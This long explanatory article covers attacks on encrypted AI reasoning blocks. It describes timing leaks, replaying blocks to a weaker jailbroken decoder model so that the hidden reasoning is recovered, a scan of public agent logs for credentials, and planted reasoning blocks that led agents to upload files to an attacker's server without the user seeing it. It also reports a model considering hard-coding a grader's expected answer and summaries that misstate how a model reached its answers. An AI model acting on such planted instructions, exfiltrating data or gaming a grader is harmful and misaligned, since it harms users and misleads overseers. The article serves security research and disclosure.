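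Green's attacker has an easier job than these eavesdroppers, who must rely on differences that arise naturally. The attacker chooses the computation, so he can make the gap between a 0 and a 1 as wide as he likes, and he can ask again if the result is unclear. This makes Green's result easy to believe even though he gives no error rate. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) use the same idea against users in *SkillWatermark*. Their harmless-looking instructions make the amount of traffic depend on what a user asked, but they didn't measure how accurately an observer could recover that information.

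### Why the leak is hard to close

Better encryption would not help much. Modern encryption hides what a message contains but roughly preserves its length, which McDonald and Bar Or write as

$$\mathrm{size}(\text{ciphertext}) = \mathrm{size}(\text{plaintext}) + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Binding blocks to an account or session would stop replays and leave their length as it was. A provider could stop sending blocks altogether and keep the reasoning on its own servers, but customers would still see the token count and the response time.

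The obvious remedy is to make every response look the same, which for the blocks means padding the reasoning with filler to a fixed size. Reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, so a 300-token block might have to grow a hundredfold, and the customer's program would send the padded block back with each later request. The provider would also have to hide the token count, which is awkward when customers pay by the token.

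Fixed response times would make users wait as long for a quick answer as for the slowest one. Zhang and colleagues estimated the overhead of padding translations so that every language took equally long. It averaged 93 percent for a model that needed about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and around 13 percent for two models with more even counts. The gap between easy and hard reasoning is far wider than the gap between languages. Similar defences for web browsing also have high overheads. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites one that adds 78 percent to delays and 135 percent to traffic.

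Defenses with less overhead give less protection. After McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random filler to each piece of a streamed answer, which lowered the attack's score on one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. This kind of filler doesn't hide how long a model reasons before its answer begins. Random delays would make that time harder to measure, but Green's attacker could average them out over more trials or choose a longer computation.

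A provider might instead try to detect the attack. *Mirage* (2026), a defence against a different timing leak, delays responses only to traffic that contains many related requests, which an attacker has to send because each probe reveals only a few bits. Green's test would also be conspicuous because it sends ten near-identical requests for every bit, although an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

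Anthropic saw no security implications in the finding and proposed leaving the matter largely to developers. They can keep secrets out of the model's instructions, which is the surest protection. They can also turn reasoning off on some models, so that the model would have to compute the checksum in its visible output or not at all. But Anthropic doesn't allow this on several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Developers also can't hold the length of reasoning constant, because Claude adjusts it to the difficulty of the request, and the token budget that some older models accept is only a target.

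Green himself suggests a "policy gate", a check that stops the model from reasoning about a secret. But he notes that applying the policy often requires reasoning. A request can depend on the secret without naming it, and recognizing this may take some thought. If the model running the check can see the secret, the length of the check could also reveal information about it.

Some checks may need little or no reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that in several open models, a measure related to refusal is already high at the first token of reasoning, although that research concerns harmful requests. The separate guard in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) takes only about 33 milliseconds per query on average, but that speed would help only if the guard recognised requests like Green's.

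A gate's decisions can also leak a secret. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), researchers gave models a secret code and asked them to repeat a list of three-character strings. Some models revealed a piece of the code by repeating every string except one and explaining that it overlapped with something confidential. A safer design would use a separate gate that is told the application has a secret but not what it is. Then neither the gate's decision nor the time it takes could depend on the secret's value, however long it reasoned.

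## Controlled tests that recovered the hidden text

Green published his findings partly so that others could look for wording that would make a model repeat a block's contents. On August 10, 2026, eight researchers reported that they could make models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this. Five of them, including Alexander Panfilov and David Schmotz, work at research institutes in Tübingen. Ilia Shumailov is at AI Sequrity Company, Luca Beurer-Kellner is at the security company Snyk, and Joachim Schaeffer is at MATS Research. Panfilov, Schmotz and Shumailov contributed equally.

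Panfilov and colleagues credit Green with showing that blocks work outside the conversation they came from. They also adopt his description of the blocks as authenticated encryption and his inference that each provider uses a single key. They added a reliable way to extract text from a block, extended the tests to Google, worked out which models could read which other models' blocks, and measured how much of the hidden text they recovered. They did this in early July as ordinary customers, with no access to the providers' servers or the models' internals. The project used about $30,000 of API credits.

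### Three kinds of compatibility

The paper distinguishes three kinds of "reasoning compatibility". Each has a legitimate use as well as a use for an attacker.

| Blocks work across | Legitimate use | Use for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| sessions | editing or shortening a long conversation | placing a genuine block in a conversation that never took place |
| users | resuming a session that someone else has shared | having the provider decrypt a stranger's reasoning |
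| models | switching to a cheaper model partway through a task | choosing which model receives the reasoning |

A provider could allow any one of these without the others, although Panfilov and colleagues present them as increasingly permissive. Suppose Ann wants to read the reasoning behind an answer she paid for. She needs blocks to work across sessions and models, but not across accounts. Ben wants to read Ann's block, so he needs them to work across accounts too. If a provider tied blocks only to accounts, Ben couldn't read Ann's block, but Ann could still recover the reasoning that the provider wants to hide from her.

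### Which models could read which blocks

For each provider, the team took blocks from six models and replayed them to other models in the same family. It counted a replay as successful if the receiving model "interacts with" the reasoning, so a block that was accepted but had no effect on the model's response did not count.

Among the Claude models, 31 of the 36 pairings worked. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 could all read one another's blocks. Fable 5 could read theirs, but none of them could read Fable 5's.

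OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, could read one another's blocks and those of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini. The older models could not read blocks from GPT-5.6, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini could not read each other's. With Google's models, all 36 pairings worked, even those involving a model built for robotics. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to reasoning from the older 2.5 series.

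OpenAI's pattern suits a customer who upgrades in the middle of a project, but it did little to protect OpenAI's best reasoning. An attack depends on how well guarded the receiving model is, and GPT-5.6 included a small, cheap model, Luna, that could read everything the large model, Sol, produced.

Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 was more effective because it left no weaker model able to read Fable 5's blocks. It also shows that a provider can limit where its blocks work without giving up the stateless design. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company says they can read each other's blocks and those of other models, but no other model can read theirs.

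These results seem to conflict with the difficulties Green reported with Claude in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Neither he nor the Tübingen team explains the difference. He may have used different Claude models, or Anthropic may have changed its service between May and July.

The block's position in the conversation may be a better explanation. In July, a tester who always put the block in the current turn would have succeeded with every GPT model but, among Claude models, only with the 4.5 generation. If the Claude models already differed in this way in May, that could explain Green's difficulties.

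### How the team recovered the text

The method uses two models from the same provider. The source model writes the reasoning, and a weaker decoder model copies it out. Writing for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the largest prime factor of 8,139,881.

1. The attacker puts the question to Claude Opus 4.8, the source model. It answers 5003, since the number is 1627 × 5003, and the API returns an encrypted block along with the answer. Obtaining a block takes no special skill. Willison (2026) published a single command that requests one from GPT-5.6 Luna.
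2. The attacker opens a new session with Claude Haiku 4.5, the decoder model, and includes the unaltered block as if Haiku had written the reasoning itself. The attacker then asks for a copy of that reasoning.
3. Anthropic's server checks the block, finds that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and gives the text to Haiku. The server would do the same for a customer who had switched to a cheaper model.
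4. Haiku writes the reasoning into its visible answer, where the attacker can read it.

The attacker never breaks the cipher or obtains a key. The paper calls the decoder model a "decryption oracle", the cryptographic term for a system that decrypts messages for someone who doesn't have the key. Strictly speaking, the server decrypts the text and the model only repeats what it receives, so a stronger cipher would not have helped.

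An attacker could also ask Opus 4.8 directly for its reasoning, but providers train their strongest models to refuse such requests and may also check both the request and the reply for signs of extraction. Cheaper models often have weaker protection. They also don't need to be capable of producing the reasoning themselves, because copying a solution is much easier than finding one. Anyone monitoring Opus 4.8 for suspicious requests would see only an arithmetic question.

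The decoder still needed a jailbreak, and the difficulty varied between companies. With Claude, one fixed request worked for all the source models in the main test. Google's models produced noisier copies. OpenAI's were the hardest, and the researchers had to make many attempts and adapt their requests to each reasoning block. OpenAI's API also blocked some replies that reproduced a long stretch of the original reasoning, so the company had evidently anticipated attempts to copy it into an answer.

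One example closely resembles Green's mostly unsuccessful attempt to extract a secret that he had told a model to keep out of its answer. The Tübingen team asked GPT-5 to choose an obscure topic in chemistry, work through it privately, and reply only "Ready" without revealing the topic. GPT-5 complied. When the team replayed the block to Luna, the recovered text showed GPT-5 considering several topics and choosing the Neber rearrangement, a reaction discovered in the 1920s.

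The block contained both the topic and the instruction to keep it private, and the recovered text refers to that instruction several times. Luna still copied everything out. This suggests that a replayed instruction alone doesn't explain why Green's secrets mostly stayed hidden, although a single case can't show how much the models' training contributed.

### How closely the recovered text matches the original

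The researchers compared the length of their copies with that of the original reasoning, using the token counts that providers report for billing. They could not compare the text word by word because only the providers have the original.

The main test used 120 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, with each of 17 source models. After recovering the reasoning for a problem, the team sent the text back to the source model as ordinary input and noted how many tokens the API counted. It used the source model for this because different models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. The measure of success is the ratio

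$$r = \frac{\text{tokens in the recovered text}}{\text{reasoning tokens billed}}.$$

According to the Snyk account, the median ratio of recovered length to original length, $r$, was 1.00 for all three providers. A complete copy gives $r = 1$. Between 82 and 89 percent of the recovered texts were within 5 percent of the original length, which for a 4,000-token original means between 3,800 and 4,200 tokens.

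This is good evidence that the decoder was copying something, because the originals varied greatly in length and the copies varied with them. The decoder received the block but not the programming problem, so the block was its only source for what the reasoning was about. If it had worked out the problem from the opening lines and solved it independently, there is no reason its solution would so often have matched the length of the source model's.

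A matching length doesn't prove that the content matches. If Haiku had written 1637 instead of 1627 in the factoring example, the arithmetic would have been wrong but the length about the same. A paraphrase can also have the right length, as can a copy that skips one passage and repeats another. The test also capped the source models' output at 12,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works on the longest reasoning.

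The procedure also made the lengths match more closely for some providers than for others. For each GPT block, the team generated up to 50 copies and chose the one with the smallest error, $|1 - r|$. If the error was still above 0.1, the team tried again with Terra, another model from the GPT-5.6 series. For each Gemini block, it generated up to 20 copies, chose the three closest in length, and had another model combine them. Selecting copies by length can produce a good match by luck. If each of 50 unrelated attempts had a 10 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the right length, at least one would succeed 99.5 percent of the time.

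The Claude results don't have this problem. The team discarded attempts in which Haiku refused or gave a confused response, but it identified these by keywords and did not select the remaining copies by length. Haiku also gave consistent copies at a setting that makes a model's wording vary between attempts. A model inventing thousands of tokens of reasoning would be unlikely to produce nearly the same text each time. The evidence that the copies are accurate is therefore strongest for Claude.

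Panfilov and colleagues also offer some checks on content. The recovered texts are more detailed than the summaries providers show customers, and they contain specific private information, such as passwords, that a decoder could not have guessed.

For a more controlled check, the researchers used published runs of ClawBench, a test in which AI agents carry out everyday tasks online for a fictional person named Alex Green. They recovered reasoning from 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5, and looked for details that the benchmark's designers had made up. The character's name, street address and email address appeared in the reasoning of both models, which shows that the decoder can reproduce exact strings from a block. A password or session token appeared only in Opus 4.7's reasoning, but GPT-5.5's original reasoning may never have contained one.

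The recovered texts may have been less complete on mathematics. To compare reasoning with summaries, the team used problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, and kept only recovered texts within 5 percent of the original length. This left 18 texts from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol, one per problem. The 2025 contest had 30 problems across two exams, so if the team tried all of them, 60 percent of the Opus texts and 50 percent of the GPT texts met this limit, well below the rates for Codeforces.

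The abstract says that the decoder outputs reasoning "verbatim", and the Snyk account says the recovered text "can be treated as the original". But elsewhere the paper calls the weaker models "fuzzy" decoders and acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can verify every token. This more cautious description fits the evidence better. Readers can reasonably trust the general course of a recovered argument, or a password that appears in it, but not every word or digit. Other researchers can no longer repeat the tests because the providers had blocked the method by August.

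### What the summaries leave out

The Tübingen team also used the recovered texts to check the summaries that customers see. On the Codeforces problems, the summaries of Claude's reasoning were about a fifth as long as the reasoning.

Any summary that short has to omit a great deal. A summary that gives a wrong idea of how the model reached its answer would be more worrying, and the paper's main example of this comes from problem 14 of the AIME. Solving it requires finding the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a given pentagon. That distance has the form $m + n\sqrt{p}$, and the answer is $m + n + p$.

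In the text recovered from Opus 4.8, the model identifies the question as a known AIME problem and gives the correct answer, 60, before starting on the geometry. It then correctly calculates two lengths inside the pentagon, but suggests 387 as a possible answer and attributes the problem to the 2019 contest. The problem and its answer were presumably in its training data. The summary begins with the law of cosines and moves on to right-angled triangles and coordinates, so a reader would think the model was still working out the answer.

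The researchers found the same habit in Opus 4.8, which stated the answer before deriving it in nine of the 18 texts they sampled. But in eight of those nine, the summary also gave the answer early, so customers could usually see what had happened. The paper's discussion mentions a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries, which sounds like more than these counts show.

The eight matching cases also support the accuracy of the recovered texts. The provider's summariser worked from the original reasoning, while the decoder worked from the block and did not see the summary. Both placed the answer near the beginning, so the decoder is unlikely to have added these early answers.

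Other distortions in the summaries are smaller. In a problem about two circles, the recovered reasoning gives the answer and continues, "Let me verify by computing." The summary replaces this with a remark about setting up coordinates, so a check looks like the original derivation.

In another problem, the area of a region has the form $a\sqrt{b}$ and the answer is $a + b$. The model first guesses from memory that the area involves 225, adds a question mark, and drops the guess. It then calculates the area as $507\sqrt{3}$, so the answer is 510. The summary presents the 225 as fact and soon after gives the calculated value, without explaining that the earlier figure was a discarded guess.

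One of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries contained no mathematics. The problem asks for a probability, and the recovered reasoning finds 1,920 favourable cases out of 10,395, simplifies the fraction to 128/693 and adds the numerator and denominator to get 821. The reasoning ends with a few thoughts about how to present the solution, and the summary covers only those. It describes a friendly step-by-step approach and concludes, "Let's dive into this task!"

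Panfilov and colleagues point out that one might expect these errors when a cheaper model summarises a more capable model's work. The sample is small, and contest problems with published answers are especially likely to produce recalled solutions. Even so, the examples matter to developers who use summaries to learn why a model gave an answer. A summary can describe the right method and still misrepresent whether the model used it to find the answer or to check one it already had.

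### Reasoning that is hard to read

Some of the recovered GPT reasoning would have been hard to follow even without a summariser. GPT-5's thoughts about chemistry begin "We need need comply" and continue in short phrases that leave out most of the small words, though a patient reader can still follow them.

A GPT-5 trace from a publicly posted session is much worse. The model is debugging an operating system that fails to display its welcome message. Some of its reasoning about memory addresses is sensible, and it catches one of its own mistakes by subtracting one address from another. But many sentences break off after a few words, and terms such as "overshadow", "marinade" and "illusions" keep appearing where they make no obvious sense, as in "Given the marinade gloom, I propose to patch stage2 assembly".

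The researchers found this kind of language widely among GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and less often in Claude and Gemini. The decoder might be partly responsible, since a poor copy could also look garbled. But in the chemistry example, the recovered text was as long as the original. The paper also compares the odd language to examples that Schoen and colleagues published in 2025, in a study with OpenAI that did not depend on recovering text from encrypted blocks. The recovered reasoning from several other GPT sessions is in clear English. This evidence makes it likely that the source models do write this way, although some individual words may be copying errors.

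The researchers are less sure which language the original reasoning was in. Some blocks from GPT and Claude decoded to reasoning in Chinese, Russian or Japanese, and in each case the user had been writing in that language. The source model may have reasoned in it too, or the decoder may have translated the text. The length test might not distinguish between these if the translation needed a similar number of tokens.

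Hard-to-read reasoning weakens OpenAI's original argument for keeping reasoning candid but hidden, because a person or program that can't understand the reasoning is less able to find signs of manipulation in it. A fluent summary may also hide the problem from customers, who can't tell that the original was barely legible.

The Tübingen team searched recovered reasoning from real sessions for the word "cheat" and found several apparent cases. In one, GPT-5.2 was asked to write a program for factoring 15 on a simulated quantum computer and considered inserting the answer that the grader expected. A keyword search can miss cheating that the model describes in other words. Panfilov and colleagues think that reliable detection would need a monitor trained on the model's own vocabulary and style of reasoning.

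## The scan of publicly posted agent logs

The Tübingen team found its examples of apparent cheating in agent logs that other people had posted online. An agent log is a saved record of a model using tools to carry out a task. Developers post these logs so that others can check a result, study how a model behaves or resume an expensive run. Many of the logs still contain the encrypted reasoning blocks.

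Suppose Ann wants to post a log of a session in which she used a password. She can delete the password from the readable text, but she can't search the encrypted blocks for it. She also can't cut one sentence out of a block, because the provider's server would reject the altered block, so she has to either keep each block intact or delete it.

Blocks worked across accounts in early July 2026, so Ben could download Ann's log, decode the blocks she had kept in it, and learn things that she could not see when she posted it.

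### How the team searched the logs

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 logs of Claude, GPT and Gemini models from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. They recovered readable text from 315,320 blocks, or about 47 per log. Of these blocks, 237,209 came from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models, and none came from Gemini models.

That was far too much text for eight people to read, so they had language models search it in two stages. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed every sensitive item in each recovered text and assigned it to a category:

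- personal information, such as names, addresses, dates of birth and payment cards;
- credentials, meaning API keys, access tokens, passwords and private keys;
- technical identifiers, such as web addresses, file paths and account numbers;
- anything else that seemed sensitive.

The team designed this stage to miss as little as possible. It flagged 76,778 items in 27,165 blocks. Many of the items were harmless, such as made-up keys in sample code or names of settings without their values.

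In the second stage, a model checked flagged items against stricter instructions. It was to accept an API key only if the key had the format of a real one and looked random, and to reject placeholders such as "changeme". It found 1,028 blocks that each contained at least one genuine item.

Panfilov and colleagues report no error rate for either stage and no human check, and the instructions favoured overcounting. When unsure, the checking model had to label an item real. If it received several values together and one was real, it had to label the whole group real. These rules may explain why file and repository paths are the largest single type in the final count, even though the instructions list file paths among the things to reject.

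The scan may also have missed genuine items. The checking model examined only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks, and the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them. If the rest had contained genuine items at the same rate, the scan would have found about 4,000 blocks with genuine items instead of 1,028. That estimate is probably too high, because 78 percent of the items flagged in the first stage were file paths, web addresses or internal identifiers, which rarely passed the second stage. The team may have set aside blocks that contained nothing else.

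The counts of API keys are probably more reliable than the counts of file paths or names, because many kinds of key have a distinctive format.

### What the different totals count

The 1,028 blocks are 0.3 percent of those decoded and came from 328 sessions, or 4.9 percent of the logs. The share of logs is higher because each log contains many blocks. Affected sessions had about three such blocks on average, perhaps because a model working with a password returns to it several times.

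Both percentages include benchmark runs (standard tests of a model, often with made-up data) and count blocks whose only sensitive item is a file path, so neither measures how often people leak credentials.

The remaining totals count distinct items, so a password that appears in ten blocks counts once.

| Category | All logs | Real user sessions | Real user sessions, absent from the visible log |
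|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The paper also gives a total of 912 for the first three categories across all logs. The 704 items from real user sessions include the "other" category, so the number from benchmarks is found by subtracting 704 from 941, not from 912.

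Benchmarks such as ClawBench, with its fictional Alex Green, contributed much of the personal information. All nine payment card numbers in the scan came from benchmark runs, as did six of the seven government identity numbers. The team notes that benchmark logs may also contain some real secrets from the people who ran them, so the figures for user sessions could leave out a few real leaks.

The best-known figures, 367 personal items and 182 credentials, come from the paper's abstract. They include benchmark data, but the abstract omits this. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the abstract without comment in a 2026 blog post, *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*. In their account for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues give the totals for all logs, but the numbers of API keys and passwords for user sessions alone.

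The most serious finding is the 126 credentials from real user sessions: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. Someone with a working API key can use a service at the key owner's expense, and a private key may let its holder log in to a server.

Half of the 704 items are technical identifiers, including 279 file or repository paths. A path can reveal a username or the name of a client's project, but it rarely gives anyone access to anything.

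### Most of the items were also in plain text

Of the 704 items from user sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the same log, where anyone could have found them with an ordinary text search. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the encrypted blocks were hiding most of the 367 personal items and 182 credentials, because it introduces those counts by saying that developers share logs without knowing what is in the blocks.

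Only 64 items, or 9 percent, appeared in the reasoning alone. They include 11 API keys, 3 access tokens and 2 passwords. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that some users had removed these items from the visible text before posting it, and that in other cases the model had included information from its memory of earlier work.

Copying errors could account for a few more of the 64 unmatched items. If the decoder model got one character of a long key wrong, the result would still look like a key but would match nothing in the visible log. This is less of a worry for the scan as a whole, because 640 items did match text elsewhere in the session, so the decoder must have copied them correctly.

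The 9 percent figure is the right measure of what replay added to the existing exposure, because 640 items would still have been in plain view if users had deleted every block and done nothing else. Panfilov and colleagues argue that this figure is not the main concern. They make a good point about the limits of cleaning, since all 62 API keys would have remained in the blocks even if every user had cleaned the visible text perfectly.

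It is also unclear how many of the keys could have been used to do damage. Neither the paper nor the Snyk account reports testing whether they still worked, which would have required using strangers' credentials. The checking model was instructed to ignore any sign that a key had expired or that its owner had cancelled it.

Both accounts call some of the recovered credentials "live". In one recovered text, the model calls a database live to distinguish it from a local one, so "live" there seems to mean "in real use". In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 calls a token valid, but this is only the model's remark.

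### Asking an agent to remove secrets

One recurring cause of leaks is a user asking the agent to anonymise a session or remove secrets from a project. The model lists the secrets in its reasoning as it works out what to remove. In the paper's main example, GPT-5.2 Codex recalled the API keys it had to remove from a project before the user published it on GitHub.

If Ann asked an agent to do this, the leak would happen as follows:

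1. Ann's project contains an API key and a database password. She asks the agent to replace both with placeholders so that she can publish the project and the log.
2. The model reads through the files and the earlier conversation. In its reasoning, it writes out the key and the password and notes where each one appears.
3. The provider encrypts this reasoning and returns it as a new block, which Ann's software adds to the log.
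4. The agent makes the replacements. Ann checks the readable text, finds no secrets, and posts everything.
5. Ben replays the new block and receives a list of Ann's secrets, possibly with notes on what each one opens.

The clean-up has therefore added a new copy of the secrets to the log. It may also leave them in the visible text, because an agent replacing a string often has to include the old string in its command. This could be one reason so many of the items appeared in both places.

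The problem can occur even when the model is cautious. In another example, a user pasted an API key into a conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model recognised this as a security issue and decided not to repeat the key in its reply, but it had already written the key in its reasoning.

Leaks also occurred during routine work. GPT-5 Codex restated database passwords while filling in a settings file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed people's names next to hairdressing services and prices while recalculating commissions. The people listed may not have known that anyone was using an AI model, let alone posting a log of it. The paper doesn't report how many leaks came from clean-up requests and how many from routine tasks.

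### Earlier evidence that models repeat private data

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that open models tend to write private information into their reasoning. Its lead author is Tommaso Green, not Matthew Green.

The researchers wrote profiles of 20 fictional people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. They asked models whether to share a particular detail in a particular situation, such as booking a restaurant table. They told the models to use placeholders like "<name>" instead of the real information in their reasoning.

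The models mostly did not follow this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder most often, in 5 percent of cases, while the other seven reasoning models did so in about 1 percent or less. Depending on the model, between 19 and 78 percent of the reasoning texts contained private data, and the figure was around half for most models.

Green and colleagues examined 100 of these leaks by hand and classified about three quarters as simple recollection. A model asked about someone's age would start by stating the age, even if it then refused to share it. The researchers compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. The clean-up leaks look like the same behavior, since asking a model to remove a password makes it recall the password.

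These percentages are much higher than the 0.3 percent in the scan, but every prompt in *Leaky Thoughts* contained private details and asked about one of them. Most blocks in a public coding log were probably produced when the model had no private details to handle. The scan adds evidence that the behavior also occurs in commercial models during real work, which Tommaso Green's team could not check because providers hide the reasoning.

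When the researchers replaced the private data in the reasoning with placeholders before the model answered, the privacy of the answers improved by about 3 percentage points on average, but the models' success at sharing appropriate details fell by about 8. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) instead treats the leaks as a failure to follow instructions. It trains models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to reason in the voice of Albert Einstein, and tests whether they then follow privacy instructions too.

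Newer open models still have the problem. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models fictional records from services such as a hospital portal and told them not to reveal one person's data to another. Protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, depending on the model. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

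This is consistent with the finding that only 9 percent of the items in the scan were hidden, because the two studies made different comparisons. Otroshi Shahreza compared the reasoning with the model's answer, while the Tübingen team compared it with everything visible in the log, including the user's messages and the tools' output. The fictional records were in the instructions given to the model, so a complete log of those tests would have shown them in plain text.

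### Logs that people keep private

The scan covered only public logs, so it can't show how common leaks are in private ones. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets because agents inside companies work with customer data and production systems. This is plausible, since people also tend to choose carefully what they publish, but the team did not measure it. Its search of public logs was not exhaustive, so the 4.9 percent figure applies only to the logs it found.

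In *AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった*, a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita, the developer jqit_suwa reported finding 5,419 reasoning blocks, with 19.6 megabytes of unreadable text, in private Claude Code logs saved locally. If the scan's rate applied to this collection, the checking model would flag about 18 of the blocks as containing something sensitive.

An outsider has to obtain a private log before trying to decode it, and at least one attacker has done so. The blogger Foma (2026) summarises a report by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, about a break-in it disclosed in November. The attacker copied a store of agent logs that Cursor shared with another company, Fireworks. A few of the logs contained credentials, affecting fewer than 0.01 percent of customers. The attacker used these credentials to reach Cursor's internal systems and then placed malicious software in its extension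 marketplace.

Although the case did not involve encrypted blocks, it shows that credentials in a very small proportion of logs can be enough for a serious attack, so the low percentages in the scan are not reassuring in themselves.

### How the team handled the recovered data

To measure the problem, Panfilov and colleagues had to decode strangers' private information without their consent. They report that they worked in an isolated environment and deleted the recovered secrets as soon as the automated labelling and counting finished. Before publishing, they shared their preliminary findings with the model providers, as well as Hugging Face and Microsoft (which owns GitHub), so that these companies could protect the people affected. They don't mention contacting those people directly.

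Quick deletion protected the owners of the secrets, but it makes the judge's accuracy harder to check because nobody can now count the mistakes in the full set of items. The isolation was also limited, since the decoding and the first stage of labelling relied on commercial models. As a result, text from OpenAI sessions passed through Anthropic's Haiku.

The paper prints several examples from real sessions with parts of the keys, names and addresses masked. In some, only the last few characters of a key are masked. The team could have masked much more without weakening its argument.

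### Advice for people who share logs

Panfilov and colleagues mainly advise deleting every reasoning block before publishing a log if the agent had access to anything private. They also advise companies not to keep raw logs containing these blocks in shared folders or code repositories, even after cleaning the readable text. More generally, users should never treat an encrypted block as a safe place to store a secret.

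Deleting the blocks has little effect on people who only want to read the log, but if someone tries to resume the session, the model loses its earlier reasoning and the service may reject the request.

The visible text needs cleaning too, because most of the items in the scan also appeared there. Secrets may remain in less obvious places. Foma describes an export feature in Hermes, another AI agent, that left out the files most likely to contain secrets but included saved copies of failed requests, with login credentials. If an agent helps with the cleaning, the user should delete the blocks afterwards, because the clean-up can produce a block that lists the secrets.

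Deleting a public log doesn't remove the copies that other people have already downloaded. According to Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues advise users to treat any sensitive information in the reasoning as breached. Users can cancel and replace an API key or password, which makes the old one useless to anyone who decodes the block, but people whose names and home addresses appeared in the logs don't have that option.

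## Demonstrations with planted instructions and withheld content

Replay can also put reasoning into someone else's conversation. In May, Green warned about this risk in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, addressing developers whose applications offer a chat window to the public. These applications communicate with the provider's API in JSON, a text format, with each message, tool result or reasoning block as a separate labelled item. If a user types something that looks like a reasoning block, a well-built application sends it as ordinary text inside the user's message. A poorly built one might let the user's browser supply whole items, and could then pass on a real block that the user had made on another account. Green thought this could make the model behave unpredictably and advised developers to sanitize their inputs, but he didn't demonstrate the attack.

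The Tübingen team tested a related danger, in which the attacker plants a block in a log and waits for someone to resume the session.

### The two planted instructions

Suppose Ben wants to plant an instruction in a log that Ann will use. He can't write it into a block, because the server would reject the altered block. But he can get a model to reason about the instruction, and the provider will encrypt that reasoning. The encryption confirms only that one of the provider's models wrote the reasoning, not that the instruction behind it came from anyone Ann should trust.

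In the first test, Panfilov and colleagues gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, a standing instruction to upload presentation files to an attacker's server. They placed the resulting reasoning block in a new session with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script that would add a closing slide to a presentation. Sol's script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to that server.

The second test was closer to a real attack. It used a long log of Opus 4.7 working on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve other models through further training. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to keep notes on research methods in a file and send them to an outside server, then inserted the resulting reasoning block near the end of the log. When the session resumed, Opus 4.7 kept the file and uploaded it after every change.

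The first attack does no harm until someone runs the script, and anyone who reads the code can find the upload. In the second attack, the agent itself sends the file. In both cases, neither the victim nor any monitor that reads only the visible conversation can see the instruction.

Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the slide test for Snyk as a victim resuming a shared session, but their paper describes a simpler set-up in which the researchers put the block into an unrelated session themselves. Only the second test involved resuming a log.

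In both tests, a weaker model wrote the reasoning and a stronger one acted on it, which is the reverse of the method for extracting hidden text. A provider that blocks one direction may therefore leave the other open. For example, Anthropic's restriction kept weaker models from reading Fable 5's blocks but let Fable 5 read theirs, so it would not have protected Fable 5 from planted instructions. The team doesn't report trying the attack on Fable 5.

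The paper's two tests show that a replayed block can change what a strong model does, which goes further than Green's case of a number reappearing in the output. They don't show how often this happens, because the paper doesn't give the number of attempts or the success rate for either test, and the attacks may have failed many times before they worked. The repeated uploads by Opus 4.7 add little evidence, since they all followed from one planted block in one log.

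The paper also doesn't compare the planted blocks with the same instructions in visible text, so its tests can't show that an instruction has more influence as reasoning than in an ordinary message. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation for the results, since a model would hardly choose the attacker's server by chance.

### What the victim has to do

Reading a poisoned log is harmless. The attack works only if Ann resumes the session with the block still in it, using a model that can read the block. The agent also needs access to something worth stealing and a way to send it out.

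People sometimes want to continue another person's expensive run, but Panfilov and colleagues don't measure how often they do so with a stranger's log. People seem more likely to resume a session from a colleague or a shared company store, which an attacker would first need to access. Green's scenario requires less from the victim, because the developer has already made the mistake by the time the attacker opens the chat window.

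### Why a model trusts its own reasoning

A model receives the whole conversation as one stream of text, in which markers separate the user's messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning. The model should treat these differently. It should be cautious about following instructions in a web page, because the page may contain false or hostile statements. But it needs to build on its own reasoning, because it would make little progress on a long task if it questioned every earlier step.

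Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify their own reasoning largely by its style. They put forged reasoning into ordinary user messages alongside 313 harmful requests and tested six OpenAI models. The models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests without the forged reasoning and about 60 percent on average with it. The latter rate was above 80 percent for o4-mini and two open models, and between 17 and 52 percent for the GPT-5 family.

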